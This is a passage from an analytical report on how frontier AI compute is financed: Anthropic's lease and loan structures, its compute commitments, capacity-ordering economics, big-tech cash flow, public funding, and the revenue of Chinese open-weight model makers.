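Suppose Anthropic stopped paying when the whole $34.5 billion was outstanding, and the racks then sold for $15 billion. The A1 and A2 lenders would receive all of it and still be owed $15 billion. Broadcom would pay them the rest, which is within its reported limit of $29 billion, and the B lenders would lose everything. If the racks sold for $32 billion, Broadcom would pay nothing and the B lenders would get back $2 billion. Broadcom could also take over the lease and find another user for the chips. Actual losses would probably be smaller, because Anthropic will have started repaying the early stages before the last racks arrive.

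The B lenders accepted exposure to Anthropic itself in return for an extra 2.75 percentage points of interest over A2, which gives a rough idea of how likely they thought a default was. If they expected to lose everything in a default and wanted no reward for taking the risk, the extra interest would imply a default chance of about 2.5% a year, or 12% over the five-year lease. If they expected to recover half their money, it would imply about 5% a year. They evidently thought Anthropic was a risky tenant but would most likely pay.

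### Epoch AI's case that finance is not the immediate limit

Epoch AI found that five project companies had borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of data centre capacity for Anthropic. They lease the buildings to Fluidstack, a data centre operator, which charges Anthropic. Google backs Fluidstack's rent payments.

At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the developer TeraWulf borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% and committed to finish the buildings. Fluidstack's lease runs for ten years, with options to extend. If Fluidstack doesn't pay its rent, Google can pay it and take over the lease, or fund a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return for this support, TeraWulf gave Google rights to acquire its shares. But Google's promises have conditions and limits, and Epoch AI suspects that the fairly high interest rate reflects these as well as the risk of construction delays.

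The building loans come to about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, so the chips account for roughly three quarters of the borrowing. The buildings and chips together cost around $45 billion per gigawatt, close to the figure of up to $50 billion that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Its main reason is that lenders provided nearly $50 billion for a programme Anthropic had announced in November 2025, when the company's annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Some lent without a guarantee from Broadcom. It also expects later deals to be easier, because the first ones create standard contracts, market prices and a record of payments.

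The timing weakens this evidence. Epoch AI regards the programme as a good test partly because much of the finance was arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. But the chip deal is 69% of the debt, and Apollo (2026) announced it on 9 June, after Anthropic's run rate had passed $47 billion. The parties had presumably negotiated for months, but the lenders must have known how fast Anthropic was growing by the time they committed.

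The supply of guarantees may also run out before the supply of loans. Broadcom (2026) says the same platform is meant to supply more than 20 gigawatts to developers including Anthropic and OpenAI through 2028. On the terms of the first deal, that would take about $690 billion of loans and expose Broadcom to losses of up to $580 billion. Its exposure would stay below that if early customers repaid while later ones were still taking delivery, but few companies could credibly guarantee even half that amount. Won Kim, who runs Broadcom's AI infrastructure partnerships and was promoting an alternative to traditional capital markets, said in Apollo's announcement that demand for compute was growing faster than those markets could accommodate.

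The cloud executives quoted in *Capital, Not Compute, is the Real AI Bottleneck*, a sponsored article in The Information, disagree with Epoch AI less than the title suggests. Nick Robbins of CoreWeave said that capital markets will always have money to build for customers with "investment-grade" contracts, meaning contracts with companies that lenders consider very likely to pay. Charles Fisher of Lambda said that lenders worry about how quickly chips lose their value and how few large customers there are. Both views fit the Anthropic deals, in which money was plentiful once a company like Google or Broadcom backed the rent payments.

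Epoch AI's forecast has held up so far. In late October, when OpenAI was struggling to fill its funding round, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley announced a $63 billion deal with Broadcom for more Anthropic capacity, almost twice the size of the June deal. AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026) reports that deliveries should begin in 2027.

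Physical production may later limit how fast the leading developers can expand their compute. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI points out that these developers don't use most of the world's AI compute, so they can expand by taking a larger share of it. Once their share is large, their compute can grow only as fast as total production, and the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

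### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's commitments are many times larger than these loans. In a filing of 10 November, it reported $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute, up from $895 billion eight days earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the amounts for the next twelve months and for the period to the end of 2030, and the rest of this table is derived from them.

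| Period | Commitments ($bn) | Average per year ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | 70.7 | 71 |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | 380.9 | 117 |
| 2031–2045 | 449.3 | 30 |

Anthropic could pay its first year of commitments almost four times over without any revenue. It had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, and its flotation and the accompanying private sale raised about $118 billion before fees, for a total of roughly $264 billion. The flotation raised $12.2 billion more than first announced because the banks running the sale used their option to buy another 147 million shares, as Anthropic (2026) confirmed on 20 November.

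The following years depend on growth, because an average of $117 billion a year is nearly 50% more than Anthropic's entire run-rate revenue in October. Anthropic states in its prospectus, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes this passage and contrasts Anthropic's long contracts with its customers' freedom to leave. At the end of June, customers had signed for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, while Anthropic's own fixed or minimum purchase commitments were about $265.6 billion, up from $54.6 billion six months before.

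To narrow this gap, Anthropic offers large customers cheaper tokens if they sign multi-year deals with a minimum spend. These deals make its sales more predictable, which makes long compute contracts safer.

Some of the commitments would be hard to escape. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic's contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon require minimum spending "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can end them only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. The minimums total about $276 billion, including a later increase in Google's that Rijo reports, and run until 2033 or 2036. By contrast, either side can cancel Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If the headline total includes the full value of the SpaceX contracts, it overstates what Anthropic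 could be forced to pay.

Anthropic is also leasing more chips directly and having partners house them, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct, partly to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that rent under this arrangement comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest. Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts last 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. Global Data Center Hub argues that a gas plant built for one tenant is riskier to lend against than chips, because the lender relies almost entirely on the tenant continuing to pay.

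### Why a fall in sales would reach compute late

Fixed contracts weaken the connection between this year's revenue and this year's compute. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in cash, revenue of $80 billion a year, compute bills of $60 billion and other costs of $15 billion. It expects to grow, so it has signed contracts that will raise its compute bill to $90 billion in the second year from now and $110 billion in the third. Then competition forces it to cut prices by a quarter, sales volume stays the same, and it can't raise new money.

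| Year | Revenue ($bn) | Compute bill ($bn) | Compute it can pay for ($bn) | Cash at year end ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 85 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | 110 | 85 | 0 |
| 4 | 60 | 110 | 45 | 0 |

The price cut has no visible effect for two years. Compute grows by half in the second year because the developer ordered it before prices fell. Between the second year and the fourth, spending halves and the developer breaks its contracts.

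A real developer would react sooner by signing no new contracts, cutting other costs and trying to renegotiate. But Anthropic arranges compute 12 to 18 months in advance, so even an immediate stop to new orders would take a year or more to slow the growth of its capacity. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI visibly cut research in the months after the price cuts of July 2026, but we can't infer much from this because they were using capacity they had ordered in 2025 or early 2026, when they expected different prices.

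Some funding would shrink faster. Under an agreement from March 2026, Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion of further finance until the end of 2030, but Google can defer part of it if Anthropic misses targets for its revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has always exceeded them, and it had not drawn any of the money by the end of June. If sales fell, Google could defer that part just when Anthropic was most likely to need it. On this point the starvation hypothesis is right that outside capital would fall along with sales and make the shortage worse.

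### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Google also sells Anthropic chips and cloud services, backs the rent on Anthropic's data centres, uses its models and owns some of its shares, including about $10 billion worth that it bought under the March agreement. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares in April and promised up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of compute capacity. Some of Google's money depends instead on Anthropic's sales.

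Under a separate agreement worth up to $42 billion, Broadcom lets an Anthropic subsidiary pay the quarterly fees on leased equipment with notes, which are promises to pay later. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period. Broadcom adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of collecting it in cash, so a $1 billion note would grow in five years to $1.56 billion at 9% or $1.90 billion at 13%. The 9% rate is close to the 8.5% that the B lenders charged in June, so lenders seem to roughly agree on how much interest to charge for Anthropic's unguaranteed debt.

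Critics may call arrangements like these circular finance. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a developer that then spends the $10 billion on the supplier's chips, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales and the developer can cite a higher valuation. Both look financially stronger, although no outside customer has paid for anything. Other investors may take the sales as a sign of demand for AI and invest as well.

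The amounts suggest that money from Google and Amazon covers only a small part of Anthropic's spending. Google's recent investment and the further finance it has offered total at most $30 billion, a quarter of the $121.3 billion that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. For Amazon the share is 18%. The rest has to come from customers or other investors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $13.1 billion from businesses that pay according to use, though some of those businesses are also its suppliers.

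A better objection is that the same few companies would suffer several losses at once. If Anthropic couldn't pay, Google would lose a large customer and much of the value of its shares in Anthropic, and would have to pay whatever it owed on the data centre leases. Broadcom could owe lenders up to $29 billion on the June deal alone while holding notes that Anthropic couldn't repay. This gives suppliers a strong reason to rescue a struggling developer, as the bypass hypothesis predicts. But a developer large enough to need rescuing might also damage the companies it would need help from.

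### Ordering capacity before anyone knows demand

AI companies commit to compute based on the sales they expect. At a conference in December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring in. If it orders too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it orders too much, it may not earn enough to pay for it. According to EconoTimes, he said Anthropic therefore plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

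Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, spends 30 to 40% of his time on compute decisions. *Anthropic’s CFO Reveals the Compute Gamble That Could Sink Any AI Company* (Phillips, 2026) quotes him as saying on a podcast, "If you buy too much compute, you go out of business." He considers buying too little about as dangerous, because the company would fall behind the frontier. He added that tiny changes in weekly growth lead to very different outcomes. A business that grows 2% a week is 2.8 times as large after one year and 7.8 times after two. At 3% a week, it is 4.7 times as large after one year and nearly 22 times after two.

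Economists call this kind of decision a newsvendor problem, after a street seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Suppose the developer can sell a unit of compute for 10, and committing to the unit costs 6 whether or not anyone uses it. One more unit is worth ordering if

10 × (probability that a customer will want it) > 6

so the developer should keep adding units until that probability falls to 60%. At that point there is a 40% chance that demand will be no higher than the amount ordered. In general, the best order is the quantity *q* at which

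probability that demand is at most *q* = (margin per unit) / (margin per unit + cost of an idle unit)

which here is 4/(4 + 6) = 0.40. If competition pushes the price down to 7, the margin is only 1 and the fraction falls to 1/7, about 0.14. Should the developer think that demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 300 units, it would order 180 units at the old price and about 129 at the new one. Its order falls by 29% even though it expects just as many customers as before.

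When an idle unit is worth nothing, as in this example, the fraction is the gross margin, so the effect of a price cut depends heavily on the starting margin. Kahn puts Anthropic's cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026. With revenue of $16.3 billion, that gives a margin of 85%. If the $2.4 billion covers all the serving costs, a 30% price cut would lower the fraction only from 0.85 to 0.79, and the order in the example from 270 units to 257. Open-weight models could reduce Anthropic's orders far more by making it expect fewer customers.

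Amodei's 10th percentile is much more cautious than the percentile the formula gives at either margin. One reason is that the formula counts every lost dollar equally, while a developer that can't pay its bills may lose the whole company. Amodei may also have meant that Anthropic orders as much compute as it could still pay for in a bad year, which could be far more than it would need that year.

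A company that orders only enough for the 10th percentile of demand will run short nine times out of ten, so Anthropic's expensive short-term rentals in the third quarter are unsurprising. Being able to rent at short notice is also a reason to order less in advance. If the developer can always get an extra unit for 9, each unit it failed to order costs it an extra 3 instead of a lost margin of 4, and the best fraction falls from 0.40 to 0.33.

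The analysis above covers only serving capacity. Experiments don't earn revenue by the token, so a developer decides separately how much research compute to order, based on what it thinks better models will be worth and how much money it can raise. The two decisions still affect each other because researchers can use many of the chips that customers leave idle. If a spare unit is worth 3 to them, an unsold unit costs the developer 3 instead of 6, and at a price of 7 the best fraction rises from 0.14 to 0.25. A developer that values research highly would therefore order more capacity than its sales seem to justify, even when margins are thin.

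## Developers paid for by other businesses and by states

Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI division can get money for research compute from a parent company without first persuading a bank or a venture fund. Epoch AI estimates that these three developers, together with OpenAI and Anthropic, used computing power equal to about 6.1 million of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2025. The three developers with parent companies used 52% of it, counting xAI, which SpaceX did not buy until February 2026.

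### Why a price cut hurts a parent company less

In the first worked example, a price cut left an independent developer $6 billion short. If the developer belonged to a company whose other businesses generated $150 billion of cash a year, the parent could cover the shortfall with 4% of that cash.

The parent also has more reason to pay, because it can earn money from a better model without selling it. Suppose a research project costs 10, and the model would bring in a gross profit of 12 from customers and another 5 by improving the parent's advertising. If cheap rivals then cut the profit from customers to 6, an independent developer would lose 4 and should drop the project, while the parent would still gain 1.

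A parent company is well protected against low prices for models, but less so against free models that are nearly as good as its own. If a free open-weight model could provide 3 of the 5 that advertising gains, only the other 2 would count in favour of doing the research, and the parent would lose 2 as well.

### What pays for AI at Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX

The three parents reported these results for July to September 2026.

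| Company | Revenue ($bn) | Largest source of revenue ($bn) | Operating income ($bn) | Capital spending ($bn) | Capital spending as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 127.6 | Google Services, 96.3 | 40.6 | 51.4 | 40% |
| Meta | 64.6 | Advertising, 63.1 | 13.0 | 34.9 | 54% |
| SpaceX | 14.6 | AI, including rented-out compute, 7.6 | 2.8 | 19.6 | 134% |

Alphabet has the most money to draw on. Google Services, which includes Search and YouTube, made an operating profit of $39.2 billion in the quarter (Rijo, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, 2026). Google Cloud made another $11.1 billion (Xinhua, *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income*, 2026). Together, these exceed Alphabet's total operating profit by $9.7 billion because Alphabet records some costs centrally, including the cost of developing its general AI models.

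Alphabet doesn't publish its revenue from selling access to Gemini, but we can estimate it roughly from traffic. Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Gemini's paid interface for developers was handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. At a hypothetical average price of $1 per million tokens, that traffic would bring in about $4.2 billion a quarter, or 3% of Alphabet's revenue. A 10% price cut would then cost Alphabet about 1% of its operating income, while the same cut at Anthropic would have quadrupled Anthropic's operating loss for the quarter.

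The bigger danger for Alphabet is that AI could reduce its advertising income. Growth in search revenue slowed from 19% in the first quarter to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) quotes a portfolio manager on fears of "AI cannibalizing the franchise". If people ask a cheap chatbot instead of searching, open-weight models could weaken the business that pays for Gemini, even though Gemini itself hardly depends on sales. There is little sign of this so far. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that search queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years.

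Meta earns even less from models. *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026) reports that Meta's apps brought in $64.16 billion in the third quarter, including $63.06 billion from advertising. The remaining $1.1 billion covers everything else the apps sell, so model sales can't have been more than 1.7% of Meta's revenue. Meta can therefore price a model like Muse Spark far below Anthropic's without worrying much about its margins.

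Meta expects to recover its AI spending mainly through advertising. Its advertising revenue rose about $13 billion from a year earlier. Meta attributes part of the increase to AI but did not specify how much, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Meta also hopes to earn fees and subscriptions from its Muse personal agents, but it gave no revenue figure for them.

Meta's virtual reality division, Reality Labs, shows how long a parent company will fund an unprofitable business. The division lost $4.1 billion in the quarter on revenue of $0.4 billion, and Meta expects it to lose $18–19 billion over the year. But even Meta has to choose between projects. It plans to move some investment from Reality Labs to AI, according to *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

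SpaceX looks more like an independent developer. Its satellite internet business, Starlink, effectively subsidises xAI, as Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX’s Pre-IPO Financials* says, but it can cover only a small part of the cost. In 2025 Starlink made an operating profit of $4.4 billion while the AI division lost $6.4 billion, according to Constellation Research's *SpaceX's IPO*. In the first quarter of 2026, $7.7 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending went to AI, and the company's cash fell by $8.9 billion (Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*). Shareholders and lenders have to supply most of the rest. Analysts expect SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, according to Gerut (2026), *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*.

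SpaceX's AI revenue also nearly tripled between the second and third quarters, but it is a poor measure of Grok sales because it includes advertising and subscriptions on the social network X, as well as income from renting computing capacity to Anthropic and Google. SpaceX can therefore profit when customers choose Claude over Grok. *SpaceX Q3 2026* (Boucher, 2026) reports that the company still plans to spend $35–40 billion in the fourth quarter.

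### Microsoft and Amazon on both sides

Microsoft and Amazon fund other companies that develop AI models and also train their own. Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring, and has its own MAI models. Amazon supplied $50 billion of the $110 billion that OpenAI raised in February 2026, has invested in Anthropic since 2023, and develops the Nova models.

Both companies also rent out computing power, and Gavin Baker counts cloud companies among those that gain when profits on models fall. If a customer moves from GPT to Kimi and runs Kimi on Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft's stake in OpenAI may lose some value, but Microsoft still sells the compute.

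Cloud companies' support for the AI developers they back has limits when chips are scarce. Anthropic's draft prospectus, as relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, states that the company's big cloud partners would not provide all the capacity it wanted and increasingly see it as a competitor. If a cloud company stops renting chips to Anthropic, it can give them to its own researchers, so the world's research compute need not fall.

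### Epoch AI's forecast and what happened next

By mid-2026 the largest technology companies were close to spending all the cash their businesses generated. In June, Epoch AI compared operating cash flow, which is the cash a business generates before any investment, with capital spending in the quarterly filings of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. It counted cash paid for property and equipment as capital spending and left out new finance leases, which commit a company to future payments but take little cash at signing. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital spending.

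Epoch AI fitted exponential trends to the companies' total operating cash flow and total capital spending from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capital spending by about 70%. At those rates, spending as a share of cash flow rises by about 38% a year (1.70/1.23 ≈ 1.38), so companies spending 72% of their cash flow would be spending all of it a year later. The two trends crossed around the third quarter of 2026. Starting the cash flow trend at other dates moved the crossing to between the second and fourth quarters, and adjusting for the seasons delayed it by about a quarter. Epoch AI presented this as a simple extrapolation and did not model how AI spending might raise later cash flow.

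The forecast for the group as a whole was fairly accurate. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026, for a free cash flow of about −$14 billion, compared with $143.5 billion a year earlier. Advisor Perspectives (2026) finds that free cash flow first turned negative in the second quarter of 2026, slightly earlier than Epoch AI's central estimate. The trends for individual companies were less accurate.

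| Company | When Epoch AI's trends crossed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Before June 2026 | Already negative when Epoch AI wrote |
| Amazon | About June 2026 | $1.2bn of free cash flow in the year to March, down from about $26bn |
| Alphabet | Early 2027 | −$5.9bn in the second quarter of 2026, −$9.1bn in the third |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1bn in the third quarter of 2026 |
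| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still +$18.6bn in the third quarter of 2026 |

The Amazon figures come from The Next Web (2026). Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative three quarters earlier than its trend implied, and Meta's a year earlier. However, Meta counts finance lease repayments as capital spending and Epoch AI does not, so Meta may have had a small surplus on Epoch AI's measure. At Alphabet, changes in items such as inventory and unpaid customer bills absorbed $17.4 billion of cash in the third quarter. Without them, its operating cash flow would have been nearly $60 billion, more than enough to cover its capital spending. Alphabet has started selling complete systems of its own AI chips and may soon turn some of the inventory back into cash.

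### How deep the pockets are

Even so, spending is growing too fast for one good quarter to solve the problem. Alphabet plans capital spending of $195–205 billion in 2026 and about $300 billion in 2027. Its 2026 plan leaves $63–73 billion for the last three months of the year. Meta plans $135–145 billion in 2026. Analysts expect the industry to spend $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, up from $404 billion in 2025, according to figures Gerut quotes from Melissa Otto of S&P Global.

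The companies first found the money by returning less to their shareholders. Ehsan reports that the five cut share buybacks from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same period of 2026, freeing $68 billion. They can't do this again, because little is left to cut except $37 billion of dividends.

After that they turned to outside capital. Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares, including $10 billion worth to Berkshire Hathaway. In the third quarter it issued $28.7 billion of notes. Microsoft, which still had spare cash, sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first dollar bond sale since 2017. Meta is creating a class of shares that it could sell without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, though it also has over $82 billion in cash and securities, according to *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*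 (Phillips, 2026).

Alphabet generated $127 billion of operating cash flow in the first nine months of 2026, or about $170 billion a year. If that grows by 13%, as it did over those nine months, a rough estimate is that Alphabet will have $192 billion for its $300 billion of capital spending in 2027, a gap of $108 billion. At 23% growth, the gap is about $92 billion. Alphabet was worth about $3.5 trillion at the end of October, so it could fill either gap by selling around 3% of its shares. To raise $108 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, OpenAI would have to sell about 9% of its shares.

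Alphabet could probably sustain this level of funding for several years. Its shareholders would complain, as they did when the October results came out, but the company earned more than $40 billion of operating income in a quarter. The bypass hypothesis has its strongest support here because Alphabet can fund a frontier developer on this scale without depending on the developer's sales.

### How the spending depends on other developers

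Much of the capital spending, though, pays for data centres that the cloud businesses rent out, and frontier developers are among the largest tenants. Google Cloud's chief, Thomas Kurian, named AI labs first when he described "extraordinary" demand to investors, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026). In January 2026, Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of the $625 billion that its commercial customers had signed for but not yet paid.

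Alphabet had $567.7 billion of such contracts at the end of September, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic's $121.3 billion of commitments to Google could make up as much as 21% of the total. Another $16.8 billion comes from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

By a rough estimate, growth in compute spending by OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest independent developers, would pay for about a third of the industry's expected capital spending in 2026. The two companies spent about $24 billion on compute in 2025, and by late 2026 they were spending at a rate of about $90 billion a year. At 6% interest, a five-year lease on $34.5 billion of chips costs about $8.2 billion a year, so each dollar of annual rent pays for a little over $4 of equipment. The extra $66 billion a year would then pay for about $280 billion of equipment. The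 real share could easily be quite different, because rent also has to cover electricity and the landlord's profit, and cloud companies build for customers who will arrive a year or two later.

If price competition slowed those developers' growth, cloud companies would have less reason to build. They could keep building, because other customers also want the capacity. In March 2026, S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* reported that demand for AI computing at Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft still exceeded supply. But the companies could lose money on what they had already built or guaranteed. Alphabet alone has promised up to $98.5 billion to support other companies' data centres and power equipment.

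A fall in model revenue could reduce the tech giants' capital spending without reducing their own research. Alphabet, for example, would have more idle chips to give to DeepMind, at least until the chips had to be replaced.

### Public money

Governments had paid for very little frontier compute by the end of 2025. The five companies in Epoch AI's analysis spent about $2 billion a day in the first nine months of 2026.

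| Public commitment | Amount | Days of the five companies' capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| US defence contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (2025) | up to $0.8bn | 0.4 |
| US loan to restart a nuclear reactor that will supply Microsoft (2025) | $1bn | 0.5 |
| Investment in xAI by Humain, a Saudi state-owned company (2026) | $3bn | 1.5 |
| China's national AI investment fund (2025) | 60bn yuan, about $8bn | 4 |
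| EU fund for very large AI computing centres (2025) | €20bn, about $21bn | 10 |
| Third phase of China's chip industry fund (2024) | 344bn yuan, about $47bn | 23 |

Frontier developers received less than even these figures suggest. The defence contracts are purchases with an upper limit, the EU announced a target for a fund that would also attract private money, and China's chip fund invests in manufacturers over many years. The Chinese government also helps developers in other ways, including local subsidies for computing and electricity, so its role is larger than the two national funds suggest.

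The $500 billion Stargate data centre project was announced at the White House in January 2025 without federal funding. The main investors were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX. That November, OpenAI's Sarah Friar suggested that the government might guarantee some of the borrowing for AI infrastructure. She withdrew the remark within a day, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, said there would be no federal bailout for AI.

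The American tax system probably contributes more than any of the direct payments. Since 2025, companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable profit in the year they start using it. At the federal tax rate of 21%, a company that buys $50 billion of servers saves $10.5 billion of tax in the first year, compared with $2.1 billion a year if it deducted the cost equally over five years. The company repays the first year's extra $8.4 billion through higher taxes later, so the government has in effect given it an interest-free loan. Only a company with enough taxable profit gets the cash at once, which favours Alphabet and Microsoft over a developer that is losing money.

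A government could spend far more if it decided national security required it. For the United States, $100 billion a year is about 0.3% of national income. But where the bypass hypothesis relies on state funding, it is mostly a prediction about what governments would do in an emergency, whereas Alphabet and Meta were already funding AI development from their other businesses.

### Who would still be racing

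Price pressure may therefore do more to change which developers are in the race than to end it. If open-weight models made selling access to models unprofitable, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to shrink, find new investors or sell themselves to a larger company. Google and Meta could keep funding development from advertising income and could rent or buy some of the chips the others gave up.

xAI is an example of a developer that has already moved inside a parent. It had an operating loss twice its revenue in 2025, and after joining SpaceX it spent more on capital equipment, not less. It is an imperfect example because Elon Musk controlled both companies, and a parent with other shareholders might have demanded cuts. Microsoft or Amazon might also buy a struggling developer for its researchers and then spend much less on training.

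How much the frontier would slow depends on how far behind the surviving developers were. Google was close to the frontier in October 2026, when its newest Gemini model, Carbon, topped one index of AI capability. If Google took the lead, the best models might arrive only slightly later than they would have otherwise. The delay could grow over time, though, because Google would have fewer rivals and less reason to spend $300 billion a year to stay ahead of them.

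## How the makers of open-weight models pay for training

Open-weight models can hold prices down for long only if somebody keeps paying to train new ones. Their makers have to earn that money back while competing with companies that host the models but paid for none of the research.

### What sales covered at MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers of open-weight models, listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI took these figures from their prospectuses.

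| $ million | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Serving compute | 38 | 9 |
| Research compute | 142 | 183 |
| Staff | 48 | 72 |
| All costs | 314 | 312 |
| Revenue as share of all costs | 17% | 9% |

If serving compute was MiniMax's only cost of serving customers, its gross profit was $15 million, enough to pay for 11% of its research compute. The same calculation gives Z.ai $18 million, or 10%. But Z.ai also paid to install models on customers' own machines, and using its reported gross margin of 50% lowers the share to about 7%. Counting gross profit this way is generous because it leaves out salaries and other costs. It gives 2025 shares of 44% for Anthropic and 53% for OpenAI. If those other costs are paid first, sales paid for none of the research compute at any of the four companies.

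Z.ai's revenue then grew fivefold in a year, to 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in the first half of 2026, according to 李's *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. Its gross profit of 252 million yuan covered 12% of its research and development spending, which includes researchers' pay. That share was up from 6% a year earlier, but Z.ai needed more outside money because research spending rose by 536 million yuan and gross profit by only 156 million. Huxiu reports that MiniMax had a gross margin of 17.9% and spent 2.5 times its revenue on research in the same six months. Its gross profit therefore covered about 7% of its research spending.

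Half-year figures soon go out of date at companies growing this fast. Z.ai's sales of model access in August alone nearly matched its total revenue for the first half of the year. If it sustained August's sales for a year at the 24.6% gross margin it had been making on them, it would earn about 2.6 billion yuan in gross profit. That would cover 62% of a year's research spending at the first-half rate.

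The margin may also have improved by August. Z.ai says that since January its average price has doubled and its cost per token has fallen by about 80%. If both figures applied to the same mix of models, its margin would have risen from 19% in 2025 to above 90%. The figures probably cover different mixes, but even part of that improvement would help a lot. But Z.ai will probably spend more on research, since it raised several billion dollars in July partly to train larger models.

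### Five ways to earn money from a model

In *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, an October 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho found that six Chinese developers together earn about 10% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives their revenue run rates: about $4 billion at ByteDance, $2.4 billion at Alibaba, $1.8 billion at Z.ai, $1 billion each at Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion at MiniMax. These total $11 billion, compared with $105 billion for the two American companies. The DeepSeek figure is uncertain, since China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) relays an estimate of half as much. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover sales of model access and omit much of their other revenue from AI.

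Wu and Ho divide the income into five streams. One is consumer apps, which have very large audiences but earn little. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million monthly users. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million in the first nine months of 2025. About 6% of those users paid, and the apps' gross margin was 4.7%. A similar share of ChatGPT's users pay, so the Chinese companies' problem is more about price. A standard plan for MiniMax's video generator starts at about 55 yuan ($8), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. Advertising in Talkie, MiniMax's companion app, supplied another fifth of the company's revenue.

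Open weights damage revenue from selling model access to developers more than any other revenue stream. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter at half price and published the weights at the same time. Other hosts were selling it within hours. There were 12 of them a day later and 26 by 15 September, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Z.ai's share of the model's tokens fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. Total use of the model grew by 17% over that time, but Z.ai's traffic fell by 70%.

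The competition that keeps open models cheap hurts their makers first. Wu and Ho estimate that DeepSeek receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models. It still earns a gross margin of 70–80% on access to its V4 models because it serves them very efficiently. Its overall margin was lower, at about 45% in July, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). Free use of its chatbot may account for much of the difference.

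Custom work for companies and governments pays better. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue by installing models on customers' own machines, at a margin of nearly 49%. But each project needs its own delivery and maintenance, so costs rise almost as fast as sales. Z.ai has deliberately cut back this business, which supplied only 13.5% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

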